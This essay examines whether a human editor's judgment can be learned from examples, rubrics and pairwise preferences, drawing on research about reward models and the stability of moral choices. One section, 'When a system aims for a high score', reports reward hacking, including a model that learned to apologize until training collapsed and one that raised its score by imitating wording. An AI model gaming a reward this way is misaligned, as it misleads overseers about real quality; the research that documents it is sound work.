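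Getting the rules out of people was slow, though. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called it the bottleneck. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck describe a typical interview, in which the specialist agrees that a rule is true, then adds that once you've seen enough cases, it isn't. At that point, they write, the knowledge threatens to become "ten thousand special cases". XCON, which checked computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, grew from under 1,000 rules to more than 10,000 in about a decade, and its staff had to keep rewriting them as the products changed. This is roughly what one would expect if McDowell's claim were true, but also if a complete list of rules existed and took too much work to write and maintain.

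### Learning from examples instead

The main reply to this argument is that a trained model doesn't need the expert to state anything. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set came from interviews with a plant pathologist. A program derived the other from several hundred diagnosed plants, and its rules did better. Software can now learn to recognise faces, Polanyi's own example, from labelled photographs, without anyone explaining how people do it.

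The argument that every finite list of rules fails somewhere is more plausible if a "rule" is something that one person can state and another can apply, and in that case it doesn't cover trained models. Under a broader definition, a trained model could also count as a list of rules, because it consists of a finite set of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them. But the editor's brain is finite too, so an argument that ruled out every finite mechanism would presumably mean that she couldn't have her own standard either.

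The reply answers Polanyi's objection better than Wittgenstein's. Wittgenstein's pupil had seen plenty of correct examples and still wrote 1004. Similarly, a model that agreed with the editor about 2,000 submissions could still disagree about the next one.

Learning from examples also suits some kinds of tacit knowledge better than others. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies how scientists pass on their skills, distinguishes three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

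**Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because of how they deal with one another. They may be keeping it secret or not realise that the other person lacks it. Western laboratories struggled for years to reproduce a Russian team's measurements of sapphire crystals, and began to doubt the results, until scientists from both sides made the measurements together. The editor may never have mentioned that she dislikes essays that open with the weather. A longer interview or her archive could reveal this.

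**Somatic** tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, depends on human bodies and brains. The editor may hear at once that a paragraph's rhythm is off without being able to say how. A model can learn this from her decisions without hearing the rhythm as she does, provided that rhythm affects enough of them.

**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins thinks people acquire it only by living in that society. The editor knows that a phrase became a cliché this spring, or that a joke has started to sound cruel. Language models have picked up a surprising amount of this knowledge from text alone, so living among people may not be necessary. But the knowledge keeps changing. The editor keeps up by reading and talking to people, while a model trained on an archive that ends last December will keep applying last December's sense of what is stale until someone updates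 it.

### Facts first, then the rule

Training examples must also record the kind of judgment the model is meant to make. Asking people whether a submission has certain features is often cheaper than asking them for a verdict, and it seems harmless if the verdict follows from the features. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty online workers looked at each item without seeing the code and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers then applied the code themselves, counting a violation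 if a worker had reported any of the three features. Another twenty workers saw the code and said whether the item broke it.

The first method consistently yielded more violations than the second, although logically the two should agree. On average, the share of workers whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of the individual meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features the workers disagreed about, it was significant for about 63%.

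Some harshness could come from combining three answers. If people wrongly report each feature 10% of the time, independently, they will make at least one false report about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). That probably isn't the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, workers who were judging the rule were less likely to report the feature itself. Knowing what the question was for doesn't fully explain the difference either. When the researchers told a further group about the setting, for instance that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", its answers still differed from direct verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. If so, the workers applied even a word like "large" differently depending on what their answer would imply.

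The difference carried over when the researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against direct verdicts about new items. The classifiers trained on features found too many violations. Their loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data.

The study's participants were online workers applying invented rules to strangers' lunches, so the results may not apply to an experienced editor. Her rubric also awards points for features, whereas the codes prohibited them, and the study doesn't show whether her assistant's ratings would be too high or too low. Still, the results give the publisher a reason to collect her verdicts directly instead of deriving them from ratings of individual features.

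### Rubrics as a training signal

AI developers have nonetheless returned to written criteria, especially for tasks with no answer key. In rubric-based training, an expert or another model writes a list of criteria for a task, and the model being trained produces an answer. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets. The weighted total of the criteria met then replaces the reward model's score in reinforcement learning.

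The programmers of the expert system MYCIN had to spell out what every term in a rule meant. A grader can apply a phrase like "the argument is clear" without a definition, because it has learned from text how people use the words, though it may not use them the way the editor does.

There is some evidence that rubrics work well. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, cite research in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preference-based rewards. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six inexpensive models graded answers with and without rubrics. With a rubric, their agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98 on a measure that compares real differences between answers with noise. On questions without a rubric, it was 0.466, because the models gave nearly every answer much the same mark. Graders can agree with one another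 without agreeing with an expert, and some of the rubrics allowed only two marks, which makes agreement easy. Still, a model that has trouble telling answers apart on its own seems to benefit a lot from a list of things to look for.

Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with experts' overall verdicts. For each of 30 legal tasks, they instructed a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision, depth and willingness to take a position. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers, alternating between tasks where they scored each answer with an expert-written rubric and tasks where they picked the better of two answers.

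When the researchers pooled the lawyers' picks for each task, the resulting order had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. In individual comparisons, the lawyers picked the answer from the higher level only 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Pooling many picks that are slightly better than random can produce a nearly perfect order, but it can't correct for rubric criteria that don't distinguish between the levels. When answers from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three-quarters of the time.

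However, much of the advantage of picking may come from length, because the better answers were nearly always longer. When the researchers replaced the weaker answer in 300 of the pairs with a version longer than the excellent one, the lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. In a simple model, length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing. This may not all be bias, since longer legal answers may be more thorough.

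Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for what the rubrics missed. Comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one, or lawyers may recognise persuasive force and strategic judgment that they can't list in advance. The advantage of comparing was smallest among the most senior lawyers, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. If such tacit knowledge were the main reason, one would expect the most experienced lawyers to benefit most.

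The experiment also isn't quite the test the publisher needs, because other lawyers wrote the rubrics and no participant used both methods on the same task. The British exam markers came closer, since they gave every essay both an overall mark and ratings on the criteria, but they used their department's rubric rather than their own. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, adds that the three levels differed in every quality at once. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, which a rubric records well.

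But *SoK* also describes a case where written criteria failed, in an exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. A model graded three model-written judgments using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave them between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them between 8 and 37, failing all three for fundamental errors. The grader may have missed the errors, or it may have deducted only a few points for errors that the committee thought ruined the whole judgment.

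Breaking a standard into smaller criteria doesn't reliably bring an AI grader closer to human judgment. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared AI graders that gave one overall assessment with those that scored each criterion separately. Separate criteria seemed to help when the overall instructions were complicated. On simpler essay tasks, overall assessments mostly agreed better with human judgments. In one set of tasks, GPT-4o's rank agreement with people was 0.536 for overall assessments and 0.167 for separate criteria.

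The editor could add a fifth criterion, that the piece isn't hollow, and give it enough points for the nurse's memoir to beat the bus report. The grader would then have to judge which pieces are hollow, and it may not use the word as she does. She would probably have to show it examples to explain what she means.

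## Why the same choices fit different standards

Any set of examples the editor shows a model will fit more than one standard. Suppose the clear essays in her archive were also the short ones. A model that learned to prefer clear essays and one that learned to prefer short essays would then agree about everything in the archive. They would disagree only when someone submitted a clear essay of 7,000 words or a muddled one of 900. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and doesn't settle which is true.

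Something else in the training will settle whatever her choices leave open. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They scored every item in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, and the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama version gave its highest to variants of "Freedom".

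Among ten leading reward models, those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, while those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement. Christian and colleagues traced this difference to the original language models, and it appeared again when they trained their own reward models with the same data and settings. Presumably few of the comparisons in the training data involved love or freedom, so the models kept their existing leanings.

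Results vary even with the same starting model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that used the same frozen language model and the same set of comparisons. The only difference was that each model's final scoring layer was trained in a separate run. The variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4, so the scores typically differed from their average by around 2 points. Some models may have scored everything higher than others did, which is harmless, but that didn't account for all of the variance. If the publisher trains a model on the editor's archive, the score it gives the clear 7,000-word essay could depend on which language model he started with, or on chance.

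### A goal and a way of pursuing it

A wider range of submissions would eventually distinguish a preference for clarity from a preference for brevity. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that no amount of observation can resolve.

They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of pursuing it. The goal is a reward function R, which scores outcomes and actions by how much the person wants them. The way of pursuing it is a planner p, which turns any reward function into actions and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation:

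p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, the person's policy, which describes what they choose in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of both π and how the world works, so missing data can't be the problem.

Now imagine a second editor who wants to publish the worst magazine she can and is perversely bad at it, so that she always picks the essays that serve her aim least. She makes exactly the same decisions as the first editor. To write this down, let −p be the planner that does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

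(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

In fact any goal at all fits her behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the goal and produces π regardless.

Their poker example is less strange. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. This makes sense if she wants his money and is going by the cards, which favour her. It also makes sense if she has the opposite goal, to flatter him by letting him win, and is going by his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that watching her play when she already knew Bob's hand would help show which goal she has, but they add that people who read others this way are already making a great many assumptions.

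Preferring the simplest explanation does little to distinguish the sensible editor from the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. By this measure the two editors are about equally simple, since describing the perverse one takes only two extra minus signs.

Some of the simplest explanations of the editor's choices are empty, such as that she wants nothing and just does what she does, or that her only goal in every situation is to do whatever she does. A sensible explanation might be that she wants a good magazine, but goes easy on old friends and gets careless on Friday afternoons. That explanation probably takes a longer program, because it has to specify each bias and its size.

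The argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but one could design a language in which the right answer was a single character. The claim that the sensible account is longer than the empty ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any account contains many choices that the behaviour didn't determine. They also allow planners that nobody would seriously attribute to an editor.

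A publisher who only wants the editor's decisions reproduced doesn't need to choose between the pairs of goal and planner that fit π, because they all produce the same verdict on every submission. The choice matters when he wants the model to do something she doesn't do herself, such as correct her mistakes or write essays to her taste. Earlier, she gave 85 to an essay that her formula scored at 60. Whether the extra 25 points were a mistake depends on how one divides her behaviour into aims and errors. If a competent system took the perverse editor's goal as hers, it would fill the magazine with the worst essays it could write.

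### Choosing between the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can work out what others want. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Anyone who builds a model of the editor has to supply some too.

Most preference learning assumes that people's errors are random, and rarer when the difference between the options is large. For two essays, this gives

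P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at very high β she never makes a mistake. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Reversing the sign of β and of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is the perverse editor again, and requiring β to be positive rules her out. Hardly anyone would object to that requirement.

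Assuming that errors are random is riskier. If the editor always goes easy on writers she has known for years, the formula will count an old friendship as a merit in an essay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead favour resource rationality, the assumption that people use their limited time, memory and effort fairly sensibly, but often go wrong because of those limits. A model built on this assumption can give more weight to decisions the editor made after long thought. That would probably correct for the errors she makes on Friday afternoons. It may not correct for her leniency towards friends, since she could be lenient even after a whole day's thought.

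The publisher could also ask her for reasons. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) gives the example of Reddit users who upvote posts for different unstated reasons, and treats stating the criteria as part of the solution. If the editor says she took an essay for its clarity, the theory that she likes short essays looks much weaker. But her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and it helps only if she is sincere and knows why she made her choice. The British lecturers were presumably sincere, yet they misjudged which criteria best predicted their department's marks.

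Better questions would help as well. Suppose the publisher thinks the editor is equally likely to judge by clarity or by brevity, and that in either case she has an 88% chance of picking the essay that better meets her standard. He asks her to compare a long, clear essay with a short, muddled one. If she picks the clear one, the probability that she judges by clarity rises from 50% to 88%, and if she does the same with a second such pair, it rises to about 98%. If he instead asks her to compare a short, clear essay with a long, muddled one, both standards favour the same essay, so the probability stays at 50% no matter how many such questions he asks.

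Some developers already choose the comparisons they expect to learn the most from, a method that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls active reward modeling. But the publisher can't test for brevity until he suspects it. He could train several models on the same archive and ask the editor about the essays on which they disagree most, but that won't reveal a mistake they all share. *Preference learning in shades of gray* notes that combining several reward models makes them more robust but doesn't remove every blind spot.

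### What a pick leaves out

Suppose the editor compares many memoirs with many investigations and picks each kind about half the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two kinds similar scores. She may well think they are equally good, but there are other possible explanations, and we can't tell from her picks which is right.

If the software makes the editor pick one of two answers, she can't report a tie. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined what such forced choices hide. They took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The preferences predicted by a widely used reward model correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one right answer, but only at 0.57 when it had several. The annotators estimated how a population would split, so the study applies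 to a single editor only by analogy. Her pick can hide her doubts much as one annotator's pick hides disagreement among readers.

She may also not have looked closely enough. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, β varies from one comparison to the next, depending on how much attention the difference gets:

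P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(η + βΔ))

Here Δ is the difference in value that the editor would find between the essays after full consideration, and η is any leaning unrelated to quality, such as favouring whichever essay she reads first. When η is 0, she picks the better essay 55% of the time if Δ is 0.2 and she reads with full attention (β = 1), but also if Δ is 2 and β is only 0.1. Her picks depend on the product of β and Δ, so they can't show whether the essays were nearly equal or she was skimming.

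This can put essays in the wrong order even if most of her picks are right. Xing gives an example with three options, which here can be essays A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. If she compares each pair 100 times, she might pick A over B 60 times, A over C 60 times, and B over C 88 times, perhaps because B and C cover the same story and the gaps in C are easy to see. A then wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. When all pairs come up equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking follows the total number of wins, so it puts B first, even though A is the best essay and she picked the better essay more often than not in every pair.

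Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. After removing ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs of chatbots with few votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. Giving each chatbot a single score could not produce about 4.2% of the pattern in these votes, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance alone. The excess was statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling people who disagree, so it isn't clear evidence of uneven attention.

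Recording how long the editor takes could help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice didn't. Essays are much more complicated than bars, and the editor might linger over one because she is enjoying it. Asking her a few questions when she is fresh may be more useful than asking many when she is tired. In Xing's model, the minimum number of picks needed to tell which of two similar options is better grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention (β) means roughly a hundred times as many picks.

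A pick also omits how much better the chosen option was. Suppose the publisher wants a model to write three news items, and it can't tell in advance which approach will suit which item, so it has to use a bold approach or a steady one for all three. The editor would value the results like this:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Steady | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

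She would pick the bold version of the first two items and the steady version of the third. Based on these picks, the publisher would choose the bold approach, although the steady one is better overall. If the steady versions had been worth only 1 point each, she would have made the same picks, but the bold approach would have been much better. The publisher can't tell these two situations apart from her picks alone.

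Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, and whatever the training method, the trained model falls well short of the best one available for some goals. The possible shortfall grows with the number of approaches the model can choose between. Zhao and colleagues show that the problem remains under one version of the assumption that people waver less when the difference between options is large, even though this assumption might seem to let us infer the strength of a preference from how often the editor wavers.

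They recommend asking people for scores. But the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment were better at telling good answers from weaker ones when they compared them than when they scored them with a rubric. Scores might therefore show the publisher how much better the editor thinks one essay is than another, but be less reliable than comparisons. As a compromise, he could ask the editor to say whether the better essay is slightly better or much better.

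### Values that resist a single scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that preferences lose the content of the values behind them. Philosophers call "better" a thin concept because it ranks things without describing them. "Candid", "cruel" and "hollow" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The editor thinks about essays largely in thick concepts, but a record of her picks shows only which essays she thought were better.

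A model could learn how much weight she gives to candour and freshness if both were features of the essay, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such concepts reduce to observable features. To judge whether a research paper is novel, for example, one has to compare it with what other people already know. Similarly, the same essay about grief is less fresh as the fifth on that subject in a year than as the first. A reward model that is given only the essay cannot represent that difference, however many comparisons it is trained on.

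They also argue that some values can't always be placed on a common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

The editor could be in this position with the nurse's memoir and a fine investigation. A common test is to improve one of them slightly. If the two were exactly equal, sharpening a paragraph of the memoir would make it the better piece. If she still can't say which is better, they weren't equal. Giving each piece a single score can't represent her view, because the scores would either tie or rank one piece above the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences, and suggest giving each option several scores, or a range,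 instead of one.

There are good arguments for preference data, some of them made by its critics. Comparisons are easy to collect, and Padmakumar and colleagues note that training on them has been surprisingly effective at making language models helpful. Zhao and colleagues add that comparisons can reward subtle improvements in quality.

Whether or not the editor's values share a scale, she has to choose when there is room for only one of the two pieces, and a model meant to make her decisions has to predict which one she would run. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Choosing essays for one magazine with settled aims may be narrow enough, at least in most months.

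Moreover, a thin label doesn't have to produce a thin model. A reward model processes the whole essay, and the language model inside it has learned a lot about how people use words like "candid". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think that language models may approximate the meanings of many such words. The editor's picks might only need to identify the right concept among those the model already has. This seems to me the best reply, but underdetermination is still a problem, because the same picks could also fit the wrong concept.

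### When a system aims for a high score

A wrong concept does the least harm when the model only sorts essays like those in the archive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons support more than one conclusion about cases outside the range of the data. For example, if all the rejected options were obviously bad, a model may learn only coarse differences of format. Many of the editor's 1,800 rejections were presumably hopeless. A system that writes its own essays can also produce kinds of text nobody ever sent her.

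Suppose she judges only by clarity, but the learned score is the average of clarity and brevity, because the clearer submissions in the archive also tended to be briefer. The average ranks those old submissions well. A system then writes two new drafts. Draft A gets 9 for clarity and 3 for brevity, so its learned score is 6. Draft B gets 5 for clarity and 9 for brevity, so its learned score is 7. The system picks B, which is much less clear.

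The harm can grow as the system searches harder. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the system writes it | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned score ranks the two common outputs correctly and misjudges only the rare, poor one. If the system writes one draft, its average true quality is 0.74. If it writes five and keeps the one with the highest learned score, the average rises to 0.84, because the five nearly always include a good draft and seldom a poor one. With 20 drafts, the average falls to 0.73. With 100, there is an 87% chance that at least one is poor, in which case the system keeps a poor one, and the average drops to 0.47 even though the learned score of the chosen draft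 has risen throughout.

Gao and colleagues found this pattern in language models in 2022. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, they optimized increasingly hard against a learned reward model and measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the learned model's score kept rising. Because the gold score also came from a model, the experiment didn't measure what people thought of the results.

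More recent work shows that the decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Scoring errors do no harm if they raise every draft's score equally, but they can lower quality if they raise some drafts' scores more than others and the system can write those drafts.

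Such errors can be crude. In a 2026 case cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a change to a system's prompt raised its score for giving the right rationale from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system achieved this by imitating wording and became no more precise at identifying defects. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model in training apologized more and more until training collapsed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a related weakness, in which rewording two answers without changing their substance reverses the reward model's preference between them.

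A model of one person may be more vulnerable to this than a model of a crowd. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that personal reward models learn from limited and possibly narrow feedback, so they can more easily learn a shortcut instead of the person's actual preferences. Pooling many people's picks causes other problems. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled picks can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, and that averaging contradictory picks creates patterns a system can exploit. With only the editor's picks, the publisher has fewer contradictions but much less data.

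He can reduce the problem by showing her the system's highest-scoring drafts. If she picks draft A over draft B, she supplies evidence that the archive lacked, because the two drafts separate clarity from brevity. He doesn't have to suspect brevity beforehand, since the search for high scores turns up the test case. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the divergence between learned and true scores, but each round helps less than the one before. Each round also requires the editor to spend more hours on machine-written essays, and it helps only if she is still judging by the standard she used in the previous round.

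## Whether a person has a stable standard to learn

A model can learn the editor's standard only if that standard stays the same for long enough. She accepted the nurse's memoir after two pages, but if she came across it again in six months, having forgotten it, she might turn it down. The publisher would then have two opposite decisions about the same text. She might have made a mistake, changed her mind, or never had a firm view of it.

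### Preferences made up in the asking

Many psychologists doubt that people have a full set of preferences before anyone asks about them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) sums up two decades of research as suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic write in *The Construction of Preference* that people may do this with whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

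Much of the evidence comes from experiments with bets. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90, so both pay $9 on average. Many people would rather play the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. Braga (2003) notes in *Preference Reversal* that people quite often choose the bet they value less.

A person might choose a safer bet over a riskier one, yet be willing to sell the safer bet for $8 and the riskier one for $12. Their preferences may run in a circle, since they apparently prefer the riskier bet to $10 in cash, $10 in cash to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. Or choosing and pricing may produce different orders, which would violate procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same answer. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if their order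 depends on the method. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from this research, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology.

If the editor scored twenty essays one at a time on Monday and compared them in pairs on Tuesday, she might produce two different rankings. A model trained on Monday's answers would differ from one trained on Tuesday's, and it isn't obvious which would better capture her judgment.

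The opposing view is that a person's noisy answers reflect a stable standard. Most preference learning assumes this when it treats inconsistent picks as random error. Someone who holds this view can say that preference reversals only show that one of the methods of asking is bad, and that people can still have a stable standard. For example, asking for a price may draw people's attention to the $90 prize.

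With a scale, though, we can find out which reading is wrong. The nearest equivalent for the editor would be to show her both rankings and ask which she stands by. If she immediately recognises one as a mistake, she probably had a standard that one method measured badly. If she has to think hard, she may be forming the standard as she answers.

### The same patients again

The experiments with bets change the question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how steady people are when the question stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

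In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave at least 300 answers. On three easy pairs of patients, where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On three hard pairs, they did so between 86% and 88% of the time. Only five people answered all six pairs the same way every time. Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because the unusual answers to hard pairs took longer (a median of 8 seconds, against 6 for the usual ones). People wavered most when the two patients had similar scores under the weights fitted to their answers. A fixed standard with random errors would produce the same pattern, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

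Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. The 80% figure may understate how consistently each person judged, because a session of 60 answers isn't much to fit a model to. The researchers therefore simulated a judge who applied the same five rules in the same order every time. Models fitted to different sessions of this judge agreed on only about 89% of pairs, so the fitting could account for more than half of the disagreement between models of one person.

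Boerstler and colleagues treat the rest as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions. Some people may have, but a person with a fixed standard who sometimes makes mistakes would also produce models that disagree more than the simulated judge's, because that judge made no mistakes.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions of 60 pairs each, and 132 completed all five. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The appendices to the extended version, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), list them, including this one, in which four features favour each patient:

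| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

On average, people departed from their own most common answer between about 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The rates were lowest for pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. A rate of 20% is less consistent than it sounds, because someone who answered by flipping a coin at each of six showings would depart from their most common answer only about 34% of the time on average. Whichever side came up more often would count as their usual answer.

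People also wavered more when they took more features into account or thought for longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak support for this, because random errors would produce it too.

The drift between sessions is better evidence. If people had fixed standards and made random errors, models fitted to sessions a week apart should agree as well as models fitted to sessions two days apart. Instead, they agreed less as the gap grew. The effect was small (a correlation of −0.12), but the five sessions were about two days apart and spanned a little over eight days on average. The editor's archive covers years, and her standards may have changed much more in that time.

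Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by whether their answers were steadier than the median and whether their fitted models were. The two measures usually agreed, with 147 people steady on both, 153 unsteady on both, and about 50 in each mixed group. People with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those who were unsteady on both measures used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

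Unsteady people were harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points with GPT-2, an older language model that the researchers trained on everyone's pooled answers. Models of the unsteady group also tended to get slowly worse with time. In the appendices to *Moral Change or Noise?*, the error of models trained on this group's first session rises by less than one percentage point each time the number of later questions doubles.

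### How people explained their choices

An earlier paper, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about similar choices. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee, discussed which features should matter, and then talked through three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs were ones on which many people had changed their answers in Boerstler and colleagues' study.

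Half of the participants applied thresholds to the numbers or transformed them in other ways. Some considered only whether a patient had children, not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent is terrible for one child or for two: "I think the suffering is enormous in both situations." Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

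People also took shortcuts. They ignored features on which the patients barely differed, or cancelled pros against cons and decided by what remained. Eight settled at least one difficult pair by a single feature, such as years of life gained. Four gave each patient points instead. Most thought weighing the features best described their method, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more.

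These habits can make a consistent person look inconsistent. Suppose someone always favours the patient who has waited longer if the gap is at least three years, and ignores waiting time otherwise. A weighted sum can't represent that rule. If one session includes many long gaps and the next mostly short ones, the fitted weight on waiting time will fall even though the person's rule hasn't changed. This could explain some of the apparent drift between sessions in the kidney studies.

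But four of the 20 participants really did change their minds, reversing an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found they were treating it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients could change their decision. The interviewer's questions may have prompted some of this, as people rarely have to defend their choices aloud. This complicates modeling people's judgment, because asking for their reasons may change the judgments that the reasons should explain.

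### Noise, learning and parity

Suppose the editor rejects the nurse's memoir when she sees it again. If she was tired and would accept it tomorrow, the change is **noise**. A model should ignore that rejection, or count it as one verdict among several, and give the verdict she usually gives.

She may instead have learned something. Perhaps she has read forty memoirs since, and now sees that this one leaves out the one thing it needed to tell. A model should then follow her later verdict and rely less on her old decisions about similar pieces, because averaging the old decisions with the new would produce a standard she didn't hold at either time.

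Or the memoir and the piece that would replace it may be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls **on a par**. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. A small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice, as with the memoir and the investigation earlier. The obvious reply is that one of them is better and the editor doesn't know which.

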